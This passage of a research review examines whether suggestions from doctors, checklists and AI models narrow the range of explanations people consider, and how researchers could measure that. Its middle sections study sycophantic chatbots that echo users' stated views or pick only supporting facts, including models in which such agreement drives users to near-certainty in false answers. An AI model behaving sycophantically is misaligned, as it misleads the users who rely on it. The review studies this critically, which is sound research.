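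Staal, Speelman and colleagues (2022) ran an experiment with medical interns in Rotterdam, reported in *Does a suggested diagnosis in a general practitioners’ referral question impact diagnostic reasoning*. Each intern read six fictional referral letters from a general practitioner (GP) to a hospital. Two letters gave only the patient's main complaint, such as abdominal pain. Two also suggested the correct diagnosis, and two suggested a plausible but incorrect one. The researchers varied which cases came with which kind of letter. After each letter, the interns gave their most likely diagnosis and rated their confidence in it. After all six, they saw the cases again and listed alternative diagnoses. Forty-four interns completed the experiment. The analysis included 39 of them for accuracy and confidence, and 33 for the number of alternatives.

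| GP's letter | Alternatives listed | Accuracy (0 to 1) | Confidence (0 to 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No suggestion | 1.85 | 0.46 | 6.23 |
| Correct suggestion | 1.52 | 0.57 | 6.21 |
| Incorrect suggestion | 1.42 | 0.51 | 6.36 |

The interns listed fewer alternatives when a letter included a suggestion, whether correct or incorrect, than when it had none. The differences were small, at 0.32 standard deviations for correct suggestions and 0.41 for incorrect ones. Accuracy and confidence did not differ significantly, so a researcher who had recorded only the leading diagnosis and the interns' confidence in it would have concluded that the suggestions had no effect. The manager's friend could miss a loss of breadth for the same reason.

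A sample of 39 could easily miss a moderate change in accuracy. The average also combines cases in which the suggestion had opposite effects. In one case the true diagnosis was ovarian torsion, a twisted ovary, which interns probably knew less well than appendicitis. Only 17% got it right without a suggestion, compared with 50% when the GP had suggested it. The suggestion gave many interns a hypothesis they would otherwise have missed.

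The fall in the count may also overstate the change in the interns' thinking. If the letter already mentioned appendicitis, for example, some interns may not have bothered to write it down again. The count fell by less than half a diagnosis per case, so a minority of interns doing this would be enough to produce the drop. Staal and colleagues also deliberately asked for alternatives late, because asking after each case might have prompted the interns to reflect and so weakened the effect of the suggestion. The lists therefore show what occurred to the interns on a second look, which may differ from what they considered at first.

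### Why a list of suggestions made no clear difference

Kourtidis, Nurek and colleagues (2022) reported three experiments with English family physicians in *Influences of early diagnostic suggestions on clinical reasoning*. They hoped that suggestions would make physicians more open to other diagnoses. The second experiment, with 248 physicians, was the first to count alternative diagnoses. Each physician read a short description of a patient, typed an initial diagnosis and rated how certain it was. They could then request up to seven further facts, which the researchers designed to favour no diagnosis, before giving a final diagnosis and any alternatives. Every physician worked through one case without help and then a second in which a list of 12 possible diagnoses appeared after they typed their own.

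The physicians listed an average of 1.32 alternatives without the list and 1.25 with it, a gap of about 0.06 standard deviations that was not significant. But the two studies conflict less than they appear to. The interns listed 22% more alternatives without a suggestion than with a correct one, and 30% more than with an incorrect one. The physicians listed an estimated 6% more without the list, and the data were compatible with anything from 9% fewer to 23% more. That range just includes the 22% difference for interns given correct suggestions.

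The designs also differ in ways that could produce different effects. The interns read the GP's suggestion before forming a view, but the physicians had already committed to a diagnosis. If a first hypothesis keeps doctors from considering others, the physicians' own could have done so whether or not they saw the list. A single suggestion also gives a doctor one thing to confirm, while a list of 12 also offers alternatives. Kourtidis and colleagues cite an independent study by Sibbald and colleagues in which early suggestions led physicians to consider more diagnoses.

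The source of the suggestion may also matter. A GP who has examined the patient probably knows something that the letter leaves out, so an intern has some reason to drop alternatives. The physicians' list was a generic aid, and in the first experiment, which used longer lists, some participants complained that theirs was confusing. In both studies, the number of alternatives was also close to zero, so it had little room to fall. The physicians most often gave only one. Because the list always came with the second case, tiredness could also have shortened their answers and hidden a small benefit.

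The third experiment tested whether physicians were using the list to check that they were right. A new group saw the same lists without the most likely diagnosis, which was usually the one they had just typed. Among physicians who had started with that diagnosis, 18.9% of the new group later changed their minds, compared with 9.4% of those who had seen it on the list. The number of alternatives was similar (1.34 against 1.25). Seeing their own diagnosis on the list may make physicians less willing to give it up, although neither group differed significantly from physicians who had no list, 18% of whom changed their minds.

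The physicians' certainty predicted breadth better than the suggestions did. In both experiments, physicians who were more certain of their initial diagnosis listed fewer alternatives, asked for fewer facts, and rated neutral facts as more supportive of it. This is compatible with the interns' results because it compares different people.

Like the interns, the manager receives a single interpretation, but like the physicians, she has often formed a view before she asks.

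### Suggestions from language models

Recent trials of language models in medicine mostly measure whether doctors reach the right answer. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, a 2026 trial with 68 students, those who could use a model chose the correct diagnosis 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% for those without one. In one case, a rare inflammation of the blood vessels, 85.3% of students with the model got the diagnosis right, and none of those without it did. An assistant can therefore add a hypothesis that a whole group would have missed. But accuracy doesn't measure how many explanations a student considers. A student who replaces three wrong ideas with one correct answer becomes more accurate while considering fewer explanations.

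In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 101 US radiologists 20 cases each. Some had no help, while others saw GPT-4's single best diagnosis, its five likeliest diagnoses, or one diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. Only the reasoning clearly improved accuracy, by 12.2 percentage points over no help. When the model's top answer was wrong, radiologists who saw five diagnoses gave that same wrong answer in 63% to 80% of cases, compared with 25% to 31% for those who saw a single diagnosis. The size of this gap is uncertain because the model made different mistakes in each format and only a handful of the 20 cases were involved. Still, the result suggests that a list of alternatives may not keep people open to them. The radiologists submitted only one diagnosis per case, so the study doesn't show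 how many others they considered.

A September 2026 trial came closer to recording a hypothesis set. Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026), in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, had 13 Spanish physicians conduct 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. In some of them, an assistant listened and displayed a changing list of possible diagnoses. One of the researchers works for the company that makes it. The physicians could submit up to three diagnoses, and the correct one was among them in 74.6% of consultations with the assistant and 62.3% without. When the assistant's main suggestion was wrong, the physicians' first choice matched it 55.8% of the time if they could see it and 38.8% of the time, by coincidence, if they couldn't. The difference was not statistically significant. The researchers did not report whether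 physicians submitted fewer diagnoses with the assistant, but they published the data from all 260 consultations, so someone could count them. That count would miss any change in the diagnoses physicians considered beyond the three they could submit.

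## What happens when the assistant agrees with the user?

In the medical experiments, the doctors' own beliefs didn't affect what kind of letter or list they were given to read. But the manager's assistant often learns her opinion before it answers. If she writes "I think he has stopped caring", that sentence may shape the reply as much as anything the team member did. Some influence is reasonable, because she works with him every day and knows things the assistant doesn't. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) allows for this by defining a model as sycophantic about facts when it moves toward a user's belief more than that belief justifies as evidence.

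An assistant's agreement could make a user more confident in one hypothesis without giving her any reason to be. Two mathematical models show how this might happen even to someone who reasons well from what she reads.

### Looking for examples that fit

People tend to look for confirmation of their guesses even without an assistant that agrees with them. Wason (1960), in *On the failure to eliminate hypotheses in a conceptual task*, told 29 people that the numbers 2, 4, 6 followed a hidden rule and asked them to find it by proposing other sets of three. The experimenter told them whether each set followed the rule, which was that the numbers increase. Someone who suspected "even numbers going up by two" would typically try 8, 10, 12 and be told yes, but that set also fits many other rules.

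*Failing to Falsify* (Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that only six people got the rule right on their first attempt. These six proposed an average of 1.79 sets that contradicted their current guess for every set that fitted it. Among people whose first answer was wrong, the ratio was 0.24.

Positive testing means trying cases that should work if a guess is right, and it is often sensible. As Klayman and Ha pointed out in 1987, it can expose a guess that is too broad. A person who guesses "increasing numbers" when the rule is "even numbers going up by two" will find the mistake by trying 1, 5, 20. Positive testing fails when the guess is narrower than the truth, as in Wason's task, because every example that fits the guess also fits the real rule. The manager faces a similar difficulty if she checks whether her team member has been skipping meetings, because overloaded and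 ill people skip meetings as well as disengaged ones.

An assistant may not correct this habit. Jhaveri and colleagues gave a version of the task to 11 language models, all released by 2025, and every one proposed more confirming sets than contradicting ones. Prompting the models to consider opposites or track two complementary rules helped, raising the average success rate from 42% to 56% among models that reason before answering.

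### How agreement can pass for evidence

Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, show that a user can be misled even if she has no bias of her own. In their model, she starts with some degree of belief in each of several hypotheses. She states one to the assistant, choosing it with a probability equal to her belief in it. The assistant replies with an example of what she would expect to see if that hypothesis were true. She assumes the example comes from the real world and updates her beliefs by Bayes' rule, multiplying her belief in each hypothesis by the probability of the example under that hypothesis and then rescaling so that her beliefs add up to one. The process then repeats.

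Here the assistant's examples depend only on what the user said, so they contain no new information about the world. If the assistant drew them from the real world, she would move toward the truth over time, provided she was considering the true hypothesis.

Suppose the manager is considering only two explanations, disengagement and overload, and gives each a probability of 0.5. The assistant can read the team's messages and shows her one each week. Each message either shows interest in the project or doesn't, and the probability that it doesn't is 0.8 if the team member is disengaged and 0.2 if he is overloaded. She tells the assistant that she suspects disengagement, so it picks a message as if he were disengaged.

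With probability 0.8, she sees an uninterested message, and her belief in disengagement rises to

(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8.

With probability 0.2, she sees an interested one, and her belief falls to 0.2. Her average belief after one round is therefore 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. Another manager who starts with the same beliefs but happens to say "overload" ends the round with an average belief in disengagement of 0.32. Half of such managers would state each hypothesis, so the average across all of them stays at 0.5.

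The table shows the average belief in disengagement if each manager keeps stating the same hypothesis.

| Rounds | Managers who say "disengagement" | Managers who say "overload" | All managers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.68 | 0.32 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.76 | 0.24 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.97 | 0.03 | 0.50 |

After one round, every manager's belief is at either 0.8 or 0.2, and nobody is still undecided. Each manager's breadth has fallen because her belief is less evenly spread, but a study that reported only the average belief would find no change. To detect the narrowing, a researcher would have to measure the spread of each manager's beliefs or group the managers by the hypothesis they stated.

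The result for the average holds for any number of hypotheses. Write *p*(*h*) for the users' initial belief in hypothesis *h*, and *p*(*d*|*h*) for the probability of example *d* if *h* is true. The probability that a user receives example *d* is

*P*(*d*) = Σ *p*(*d*|*h*\*) *p*(*h*\*),

where the sum covers every hypothesis *h*\* that she might state. By Bayes' rule, her new belief in *h* is *p*(*d*|*h*) *p*(*h*) / *P*(*d*). The same *P*(*d*) appears in both places, because the chance that she states each hypothesis equals her belief in it. When we average over all the examples, it cancels:

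Σ *P*(*d*) × [*p*(*d*|*h*) *p*(*h*) / *P*(*d*)] = *p*(*h*) Σ *p*(*d*|*h*) = *p*(*h*).

The last step works because the probabilities of all possible examples add up to one.

This depends on people stating hypotheses in proportion to their beliefs. If every manager began by giving disengagement a probability of 0.6 and stated the more likely hypothesis, the average would rise to 0.74 after one round. Researchers could see this change but might mistake it for learning.

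Honestly chosen examples would also have moved each manager to 0.8 or 0.2 in the first round. Breadth would have fallen just as far, but the evidence would have justified it. To tell whether the narrowing was warranted, a researcher therefore needs to know how the assistant chose its examples as well as what the managers believed.

The model's list of hypotheses never changes, which is an important limitation for studying frame narrowing. The manager's belief in overload can shrink toward zero, but she never forgets that overload is possible or learns of a new explanation. The model therefore describes a loss of evenness in her beliefs, but does not cover the fixation effects that might keep a hypothesis from coming to mind at all.

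### The rule-discovery experiment

Batista and Griffiths tested their prediction on 557 people with a variant of Wason's task. The hidden rule was that all three numbers are even. Participants saw 2, 4, 6, typed a guess at the rule, and rated from 0 to 100 how likely it was to be correct. A chatbot running GPT-5.1 then showed them another set, and they guessed and rated again. They did this for three rounds, which took the median participant about five minutes.

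The researchers assigned people to five versions of the chatbot. The table leaves out one version, which had instructions to praise the participant's thinking but none about which numbers to show. Of the people assigned to that version, 11.8% found the rule.

| How the chatbot chose the next set | Found the rule | Average change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Random even numbers, whatever the guess | 29.5% | −56.8 points |
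| Even numbers that contradicted the guess | 14.1% | −20.6 points |
| Even numbers that fitted the guess | 8.4% | +9.5 points |
| No special instructions (default) | 5.9% | +5.4 points |

People who saw random sets found the rule five times as often as those who used the default chatbot. Random sets may have worked better than deliberate contradiction because they rule out more guesses at once. If a participant guessed "increases by two", the contradicting chatbot might show 2, 8, 14, which rules out that guess but still fits "increasing even numbers". For the manager, a varied sample of her team member's behaviour might similarly be more useful than an assistant that argues against whatever she said last.

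The evidence is stronger for some of these differences than for others. The researchers predicted that fewer people would find the rule with confirming sets than with contradicting ones, but the gap between 8.4% and 14.1% could easily be chance (*p* = 0.143). The default chatbot did significantly worse than the contradicting one only on a one-sided test (*p* = 0.043). The researchers had not planned to compare the default chatbot with random sets, but that difference of 24 percentage points is too large to attribute to chance.

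Dropout was higher in the group with random sets, where 16.1% gave no final confidence rating, compared with 1.8% of the group with confirming sets. People who found the task frustrating may have left. This difference in dropout is unlikely to explain the main results. Even if a sixth of the random group had left and all of them would have failed, the group's discovery rate would still have been about 25%. The missing ratings are also too few to account for the 62-point gap in the change in confidence.

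It is less clear that agreement caused the default chatbot's poor results. A set like 8, 10, 12 is an obvious next example after 2, 4, 6, and the chatbot might have shown it whatever the participant guessed. Telling these explanations apart would have required a group of participants who saw typical sets chosen without regard to their guesses.

The experiment also recorded only one hypothesis per person per round. The confidence ratings give some information about breadth, because someone who is 90% sure of one rule has only 10% left for all the others. But they don't show how many other rules the person had in mind. Confidence fell steeply in the random group because people saw their guesses fail, and some may have had no other rule to replace them.

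### How an ideal reasoner can end up sure of something false

Some people have become convinced of outlandish ideas after long conversations with chatbots, for instance that they have made a fundamental mathematical discovery. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) models how this could happen. In the model, a user is deciding between two possible answers to a question, and at first gives each a 50% chance of being true. In every round she states one answer, with a probability equal to her belief in it. The chatbot then privately looks at two facts, each of which has a 60% chance of pointing to the true answer, and reports on one of them.

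In some reports, the chatbot is sycophantic and makes whichever claim best supports the answer the user stated, even if the claim is false. In the rest, it picks one of the two facts at random and reports it truthfully. A user who suspects nothing treats every report as honest, so each one multiplies her odds for the answer it supports by 1.5 (60% divided by 40%). If she starts at 50%, twelve more reports for an answer than against it raise her confidence in it to over 99%.

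Chandra and colleagues simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each of 11 levels of sycophancy, and counted how often the user became at least 99% sure of the false answer. This almost never happened with an honest chatbot. It happened significantly more often when just 10% of replies were sycophantic, and in half of all conversations when every reply was. In the other half, the user became equally sure of the true answer. Both outcomes arose because the chatbot supported what the user said, which made her more likely to say it again, and not because it aimed to convince her of either answer. Real conversations may contain a similar loop. *The Dynamics of Delusion* (2026) reports that a statistical model in which the user and chatbot influence each other fits delusional chat logs better than one that omits the chatbot's influence on the user.

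Restricting the chatbot to true statements reduced these spirals but did not stop them, because it could still choose which facts to present. Each fact has a 40% chance of supporting the false answer, so if the chatbot can choose between two, the chance that at least one supports it is 1 − 0.6², or 64%. A user who leans toward the false answer can therefore hear mostly facts that support it.

The researchers then made the user suspect that the chatbot might be sycophantic. She knew how it chose its replies but had to estimate how often it was sycophantic as she went along. Spirals became much rarer, but when 10% to 50% of replies were sycophantic, they were still more common than with an honest chatbot. Above 50%, she could usually tell that the chatbot agreed with everything and stopped relying on it. A chatbot that only selected among facts misled her more often than one that made things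 up, probably because selection leaves fewer signs of sycophancy.

The remaining risk for this user has to be small, because someone who understands the chatbot correctly and is 99% sure of an answer should be wrong only about once in a hundred times. So she can become that sure of the false answer in only about 1% of conversations, averaged over the levels of sycophancy she thought possible. The very high rates in the model come from users who take every reply at face value. A 1% risk would still matter across a billion users, but it would be hard to detect in a study of a few hundred.

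### Do these models describe real use?

In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) gave 1,510 Americans ten decisions each from a pool of 30, such as how much money to share with a stranger or how to invest some savings. Participants first said which way they were leaning, then either decided straight away or talked to a chatbot for about three minutes. The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic, in that 62% of the considerations it raised supported the participant's leaning. Yet it brought people who leaned in opposite directions closer together, by 0.22 standard deviations, or about a fifth of the gap between them. The researchers also surveyed 249 experts, 82% of whom had expected the gap to widen.

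Agreement still had an effect. When the researchers told the chatbot to make people feel confident in their leaning, the share of supporting considerations rose to 77%, and the gap stayed about as wide as it was without a chatbot. The 102 other models they tested also raised more supporting than opposing considerations, but none reached 77%.

Their explanation is that replies contain useful information as well as a slant, and that users allow for the slant. Suppose the assistant shifts its honest estimate by an amount *β* toward whichever side the user favours, and users expect a shift of *β̄* and subtract it. If two users start a distance *D* apart and give the corrected advice a weight of *w*, the distance between them changes by

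*w* × [2(*β* − *β̄*) − *D*].

If two people start 40 points apart and each give the advice a weight of 0.25, they end up 10 points closer when the slant is what they expect. The slant would have to be 20 points stronger than they expect to cancel this, and stronger still to move them further apart. Consistent with this, people who used AI at least weekly converged more than those who used it less, though the two groups may differ in other ways.

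Other evidence suggests that people don't always make the correction. In *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, brief conversations with sycophantic chatbots made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain, and people saw these chatbots as unbiased. The chatbots' one-sided choice of facts caused these changes, while validation mainly made the conversations more enjoyable. Conlon and Schwardmann likewise found that the balance of considerations predicted people's choices better than flattery did. A polite assistant that suggests overload and illness as explanations may therefore do less harm than a blunt one that lists only signs of disengagement.

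These results don't establish whether people consider a narrower range of explanations. Conlon and Schwardmann recorded only one choice per decision, not the options each person considered, and two people's choices can move closer together while each considers fewer options. Participants became more certain that the best answer was close to the one they gave, which suggests that they spread their belief over fewer answers. Some of this added certainty was probably warranted, because their errors shrank by 0.12 standard deviations on questions with a correct answer, but there is no way to check this on matters of preference.

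It is also unclear how often real assistants behave like the ones in the models. Chandra and colleagues roughly estimated 50% to 70% of replies, based on earlier benchmark tests. In Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026), an automated grader found sycophancy in only 9% of about 38,000 conversations in which people sought personal guidance from the company's own assistant, and in 25% of those about relationships. These figures count whole conversations in which the assistant failed to push back or gave undeserved praise. A conversation could avoid both and still contain mostly considerations that support the user's view, so the rate relevant to either model could be higher.

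Anthropic also found sycophancy in 18% of conversations in which the user pushed back, twice the rate in other conversations. If the manager replies "no, he isn't overloaded", the assistant may be more likely to drop the suggestion, and she would lose an alternative it had offered her. However, 22% of people mentioned that they had sought support elsewhere, such as from friends or professionals. The users in both Bayesian models hear only from the chatbot, which makes them easier to mislead than someone who also talks to colleagues.

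The manager writes her own account each Monday, and this difference from Conlon and Schwardmann's participants could matter more. They began with a ready-made message that described the decision and gave their leaning, and most sent it unchanged. People on both sides therefore gave the chatbot nearly the same facts, and it could point them toward the same answer. If the manager is already convinced that the cause is disengagement, she may describe the curt emails and leave out the extra projects. The assistant then has little information beyond her view, which is close to what Batista and Griffiths assume. Even an assistant with no tendency to agree would be working from the facts she selected.

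She also returns to the same question for months, while their participants faced each decision once. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) reports a three-week trial in which 1,400 adults had repeated conversations, but its main outcomes included intellectual humility and feeling understood, not the hypotheses people considered.

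## How can researchers find out which hypotheses a person is considering?

A researcher can't directly observe which hypotheses the manager is considering and has to infer them from what she writes, says or looks up. Different methods can give different answers for the same person on the same day. Asking her about other explanations may also lead her to think of new ones.

### Listing and thinking aloud

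The simplest method is free listing, in which the manager writes down every explanation she is considering. The list contains only hypotheses that came to mind without help, so it suits an unaided probe. *Activating a mental simulation mind-set through generation of alternatives* (Hirt, Kardes and Markman, 2004) describes a 1987 experiment by Mayseless and Kruglanski that used a similar method. People saw photographs of everyday objects, such as a toothbrush, taken from unusual angles, and suggested as many identities for each object as they could. They suggested fewer, and were more confident, in conditions that increased their desire for a definite answer. Time pressure can increase this desire, so the manager might write a shorter list on a busy morning even if her views haven't changed.

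The number of explanations people list also depends on how many they are asked for. In *Guided Reflection Interventions Show No Effect on Diagnostic Accuracy in Medical Students*, Lambe, Hevey and Kelly (2018) asked students for a first diagnosis and then for either two or six alternatives. Students gave an average of 1.86 alternatives when asked for two and 3.03 when asked for six. The longer lists were hardly more likely to include the correct diagnosis (72% against 70%). The length of a list written to a quota therefore partly reflects how hard people try to meet the quota. Without a quota, people decide when to stop, and some may omit explanations that seem too obvious to write down.

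In a think-aloud study, the manager would say whatever came to mind as she worked on the problem. She might mention illness and dismiss it within seconds. The recording would capture the idea and her reason for dismissing it, while a written list would miss both. But she is unlikely to voice an assumption she doesn't notice, such as that the problem must lie in his attitude. Talking can also affect thinking. In some experiments, people reasoned equally well while thinking aloud, but in others, it made puzzles requiring a sudden insight harder. Recordings take a long time to transcribe and code, so this method suits a small group better than a weekly test of hundreds of people.

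### Why supplied lists mislead

A list of hypotheses doesn't show how strongly the manager believes each one, so a researcher can ask her to divide 100 points among them, with an "anything else" option for explanations not on the list. The result depends heavily on who writes the list.

The best-known evidence comes from experiments that Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein published in 1978 and described again in *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980). Participants saw a fault tree (a branching diagram of the ways a system can fail) for a car that won't start. They estimated how many of every 100 such failures each branch caused, including a branch called "all other problems". One group saw six named branches, and two other groups saw only three of the six.

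| Cause | Full diagram (93 people) | Starting system, ignition and mischief removed (29 people) | Battery, fuel and engine removed (26 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battery | 26.4 | 43.2 | – |
| Starting system | 19.5 | – | 35.7 |
| Fuel system | 19.3 | 30.9 | – |
| Ignition system | 14.4 | – | 34.3 |
| Engine | 7.6 | 11.6 | – |
| Mischief | 5.1 | – | 7.3 |
| All other problems | 7.8 | 14.0 | 22.7 |
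| Expected for "all other problems" | 7.8 | 46.8 | 61.1 |

The expected figures add the full-diagram group's estimates for the missing branches to its estimate for "all other problems". People who saw the shorter diagrams should have counted the missing causes under "all other problems", but they mostly attributed those failures to the causes they could see. The battery's share rose from 26 to 43, although they had no more information about batteries than the full-diagram group.

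Professional mechanics made the same mistake. When the diagram omitted the starting system, ignition and mischief, they gave "all other problems" 21.5, while the answers from mechanics who saw the full diagram implied 44.1. Slovic and colleagues describe the mechanics as almost as insensitive to the omissions as laypeople, but the figures suggest a larger difference. The mechanics raised their estimate by about two-fifths of the amount needed, compared with a sixth for laypeople, although the two groups had only 13 and 16 mechanics.

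Some of this may have been reasonable, since the instructions called the named branches "major deficiencies" and participants could infer that any missing cause was minor. But that inference would still mean the list influenced their answers, which is a problem for anyone using a list to measure what people already think.

A short list could make the manager's thinking look narrower than it is. If the researcher offers only disengagement, overload and "anything else", the manager may give "anything else" very few points because nothing reminded her of the other explanations. A complete list reminds her of illness and conflict, so the researcher can't tell that she had stopped thinking of them.

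The researcher could instead ask her to rate how plausible each explanation on a list is, without making the ratings add up to 100. She could then rate it as highly plausible both that he is overloaded and that he is disengaged, whereas with a fixed total, giving more points to one explanation leaves fewer for the other. But this still measures which explanations she recognises as plausible, not which ones she would think of herself.

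Giving people a list of possible explanations can change which ones they consider without significantly changing how many. In *Differential diagnosis checklists reduce diagnostic error differentially*, Kämmer, Schauber and colleagues (2021) gave 90 medical students six simulated patients who were short of breath. Some students wrote down the diagnoses they considered, while others did the same with a checklist of 17 possibilities. Students listed an average of 3.72 diagnoses without the checklist and 3.43 when it included the correct one, a difference that was not significant. But the share of lists that contained the correct diagnosis rose from 69% to 89%, a change that researchers would have missed if they had only counted diagnoses.

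Asking the questions in a particular order can limit these problems. The manager could first write her own list, then divide 100 points among its items and "anything else". She would rate a complete list of explanations only at the end of the study. Suppose illness was not on her own list. If she rates it as plausible, she had probably not thought of it, but if she rates it as implausible and can say why, she had more likely rejected it. The points will still contain some error. If she forgets to write down overload, for example, she may give its points to disengagement, as happened with the battery.

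### Watching what a person looks up

A researcher can also observe what information the manager looks for. If she checks the employee's task list, she is probably still considering overload. This method doesn't require her to name any hypotheses, so it is less likely to suggest new ones. It also shows whether a hypothesis affects what she does, since she could write "overload" on her list of hypotheses every week without ever checking his workload.

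Searches are hard to interpret because one search can serve several hypotheses. Someone might check a man's attendance record because they suspect illness, disengagement or a conflict he is avoiding. Searches also reveal little about what people suspect when they can look at nearly everything. The students in the checklist experiment could order any of 30 tests at no charge, and they ordered an average of 22 to 24 whether or not they had a checklist. A limit makes people's choices more informative, as in the experiments by Kourtidis and colleagues, where more certain physicians asked for fewer facts.

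### When asking for alternatives creates them

Asking the manager each week what else could explain her team member's behaviour may keep her from narrowing the explanations she considers. Changes that measurement causes in the people being measured are called reactivity. Reactivity is a particular problem here because psychologists use much the same question to reduce bias. *Considering the opposite* (Lord, Lepper and Preston, 1984) reports two experiments, one on how people judge evidence about social issues and one on how they test impressions of someone's personality. Prompting people to consider the opposite possibility reduced bias more than telling them to be fair and unbiased. Materials that made the opposite more noticeable also reduced bias, so giving the manager a list of explanations could have a similar effect without any instruction.

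These experiments measured bias and didn't count hypotheses. Hirt and Markman (1995) came closer to a count in *Multiple Explanation*. In their first study, 307 students read about a successful firefighter and an unsuccessful one. Some then explained why one particular relationship between a taste for risk and success in the job might hold, such as risk-takers doing better. Others explained two relationships, and a control group gave no explanation. All of them then judged how the two are related and wrote down their reasons, and coders counted how many of the three possible relationships (positive, negative or none) each answer mentioned.

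Students in the control group mentioned an average of 1.55 possibilities, compared with 1.29 among those who had explained one relationship and 1.58 among those who had explained two. Working through one explanation reduced the number of possibilities people mentioned, and explaining a second relationship brought it back to about the control group's level. If the manager works through the assistant's explanation every Monday, she resembles the students who explained one relationship. A probe that makes her explain another could undo the narrowing that the researcher wants to measure.

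Weekly probes could hide some of the assistant's effect. Suppose that, without probes, managers who use the assistant would end the winter with two hypotheses and managers who don't would end it with four. If the probes kept the first group at 3.5 and left the second at four, the study would find a difference of 0.5 instead of two. French, Miles and colleagues (2021) warn about this problem for health trials in *Reducing bias in trials due to reactions to measurement*. One of their examples is a pedometer, which encourages people to walk more when they can read it. If both groups in a trial of an exercise programme wear one, the programme may appear less effective than it is. French, Miles and colleagues recommend measuring all groups in the same way. This keeps the comparison fair, but the study of managers would still underestimate the difference by 1.5 hypotheses.

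The size of the problem is uncertain. French and colleagues think this kind of bias is often small, though their evidence comes mainly from health behaviour. In Lambe and colleagues' experiment, asking medical students for alternatives didn't make their final diagnoses more accurate. In Kämmer and colleagues' experiment, students asked to list diagnoses without a checklist were not significantly more accurate than those who gave only a final answer. But neither experiment tested how many hypotheses the students would consider the next time.

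A probe could also narrow thinking. Hirt and colleagues describe a study in which people who had to think of ten ways a war could have turned out differently found it hard and became more convinced that the outcome had been inevitable. People who had to think of only two became less convinced. Requiring the manager to list many explanations might therefore persuade them that there are few good alternatives to disengagement.

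One remedy is to have the manager explain a different workplace problem each week, so that she can't repeat last week's list. The problems would be about equally difficult and have about the same number of plausible causes. But the habit of looking for alternatives may carry over between problems. Hirt and colleagues asked some students to name either two or eight rivals to the favourite for best television sitcom. Later, students who had named two gave a favoured basketball team a lower chance of winning its division than those who had named eight, but only if they were comfortable with disorder and ambiguity (a low need for structure). The study took place in one session, so the effect may not last a week. Rotating problems also leaves out the problem that the manager discusses with the assistant, where narrowing seems most likely.

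Researchers could ask a random subset of participants each week which hypotheses they are considering. With 400 people and eight weeks, they could ask 50 people a week and nobody more than once. This would show how the average breadth of people's hypotheses changed over time, with little risk that earlier questions had affected the answers, but it couldn't show how any one person changed. Participants should not know in advance which week is theirs, because someone who expects the question may prepare for it.

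To test how much the weekly probes affect the results, researchers could randomly assign people to use the assistant or not, then randomly assign some people in each group to weekly probes and the rest to a single test at the end. If the assistant appears to cause more narrowing among people tested only once, the weekly probes were probably hiding part of its effect. This adapts the Solomon four-group design, which randomises whether people take a test at the start of a trial. French and colleagues reserve that design for trials with several signs of serious reactivity, where measuring people changes them, because it is hard to run. A study of frame narrowing is a good candidate because its main measurement closely resembles a treatment.

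Researchers can also ask people to explain a judgement and count the possibilities they mention unprompted, as Hirt and Markman did. For example, a researcher could ask the manager why she thinks the work is slipping. She might leave out hypotheses that she still considers possible, but the question wouldn't prompt her to look for more.

### Testing people with and without the assistant

A test that people take with the assistant measures something different from one they take without it. Choi (2026) used an aided test in *AI Use Conditions and Perspective Diversity in Ethical Decision-Making*, a pilot study of 29 people. Participants read about a company that had kept quiet about a product defect that might already have harmed customers, then answered five questions about what the company should do. Choi required one group to consult an AI tool before writing, allowed a second group to use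 one, and prohibited a third from using one.

Choi's Perspective Diversity Index is a count of how many of 11 perspectives an answer mentions, such as customer, legal, technical or organisational. Coders counted only perspectives that the participant had explicitly written, and gave no points for actions, procedures or outcomes. For example, describing the problem as an engineering failure earns a point, but suggesting a product recall does not.

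The group that had to use AI scored 2.30 on average, while the other two groups each scored 0.87. Overall, the groups differed significantly (*p* = 0.012). Most people who could choose whether to use AI seem not to have used it, since six of the seven who answered a question about it said they hadn't. On a separate count of arguments against their own position, the required group scored 1.96 and the prohibited group 1.47, but the three groups did not differ significantly.

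These results don't show what people would have thought of alone. An AI tool could have listed the legal, regulatory and technical perspectives, and participants could have reworded them. Their scores would then be higher even if they forgot all three by the next day. Similarly, the manager might name seven explanations with the assistant open and only two in a meeting without it. A researcher would have to test her both ways to find out, and should do the unaided test first so that the assistant's suggestions don't carry over.

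The pilot also doesn't establish whether AI caused the difference. Choi recruited the groups separately rather than assigning people at random, so the groups may have differed from the start. The study also excluded one person who had not used AI as required. The index counts perspectives, such as the legal and ethical views of a cover-up. Both views can apply at once, and neither explains why something happened, so the index is closer to a count of frames than of hypotheses.

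The low scores without AI also need careful interpretation. All participants were instructed to consider alternative perspectives, yet two groups averaged less than one. Some participants may have answered with actions, which don't count toward the score. They may also have considered perspectives that coders couldn't credit, because the manual doesn't list them and has no "other" category. A fixed set of codes, like a fault tree with missing branches, can mislead by leaving out possibilities.

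### Deciding which answers count as the same hypothesis

After free listing, researchers have to decide how many hypotheses each answer contains. If the manager writes "he's bored, he has lost his motivation, and he may be looking for another job", one coder might count one hypothesis and another three. Coders can treat two explanations as distinct if they would call for different evidence or a different remedy. Researchers should fix such rules before seeing the results, because a change in how finely coders divide the answers can look like a change in breadth.

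Agreement between coders shows how consistently they apply the rules. The simplest measure is the share of cases in which they agree, which was 91% for the number of relationships in Hirt and Markman's study. But coders also agree by chance, especially when most answers fall into one category. A statistic called kappa corrects for this:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ),

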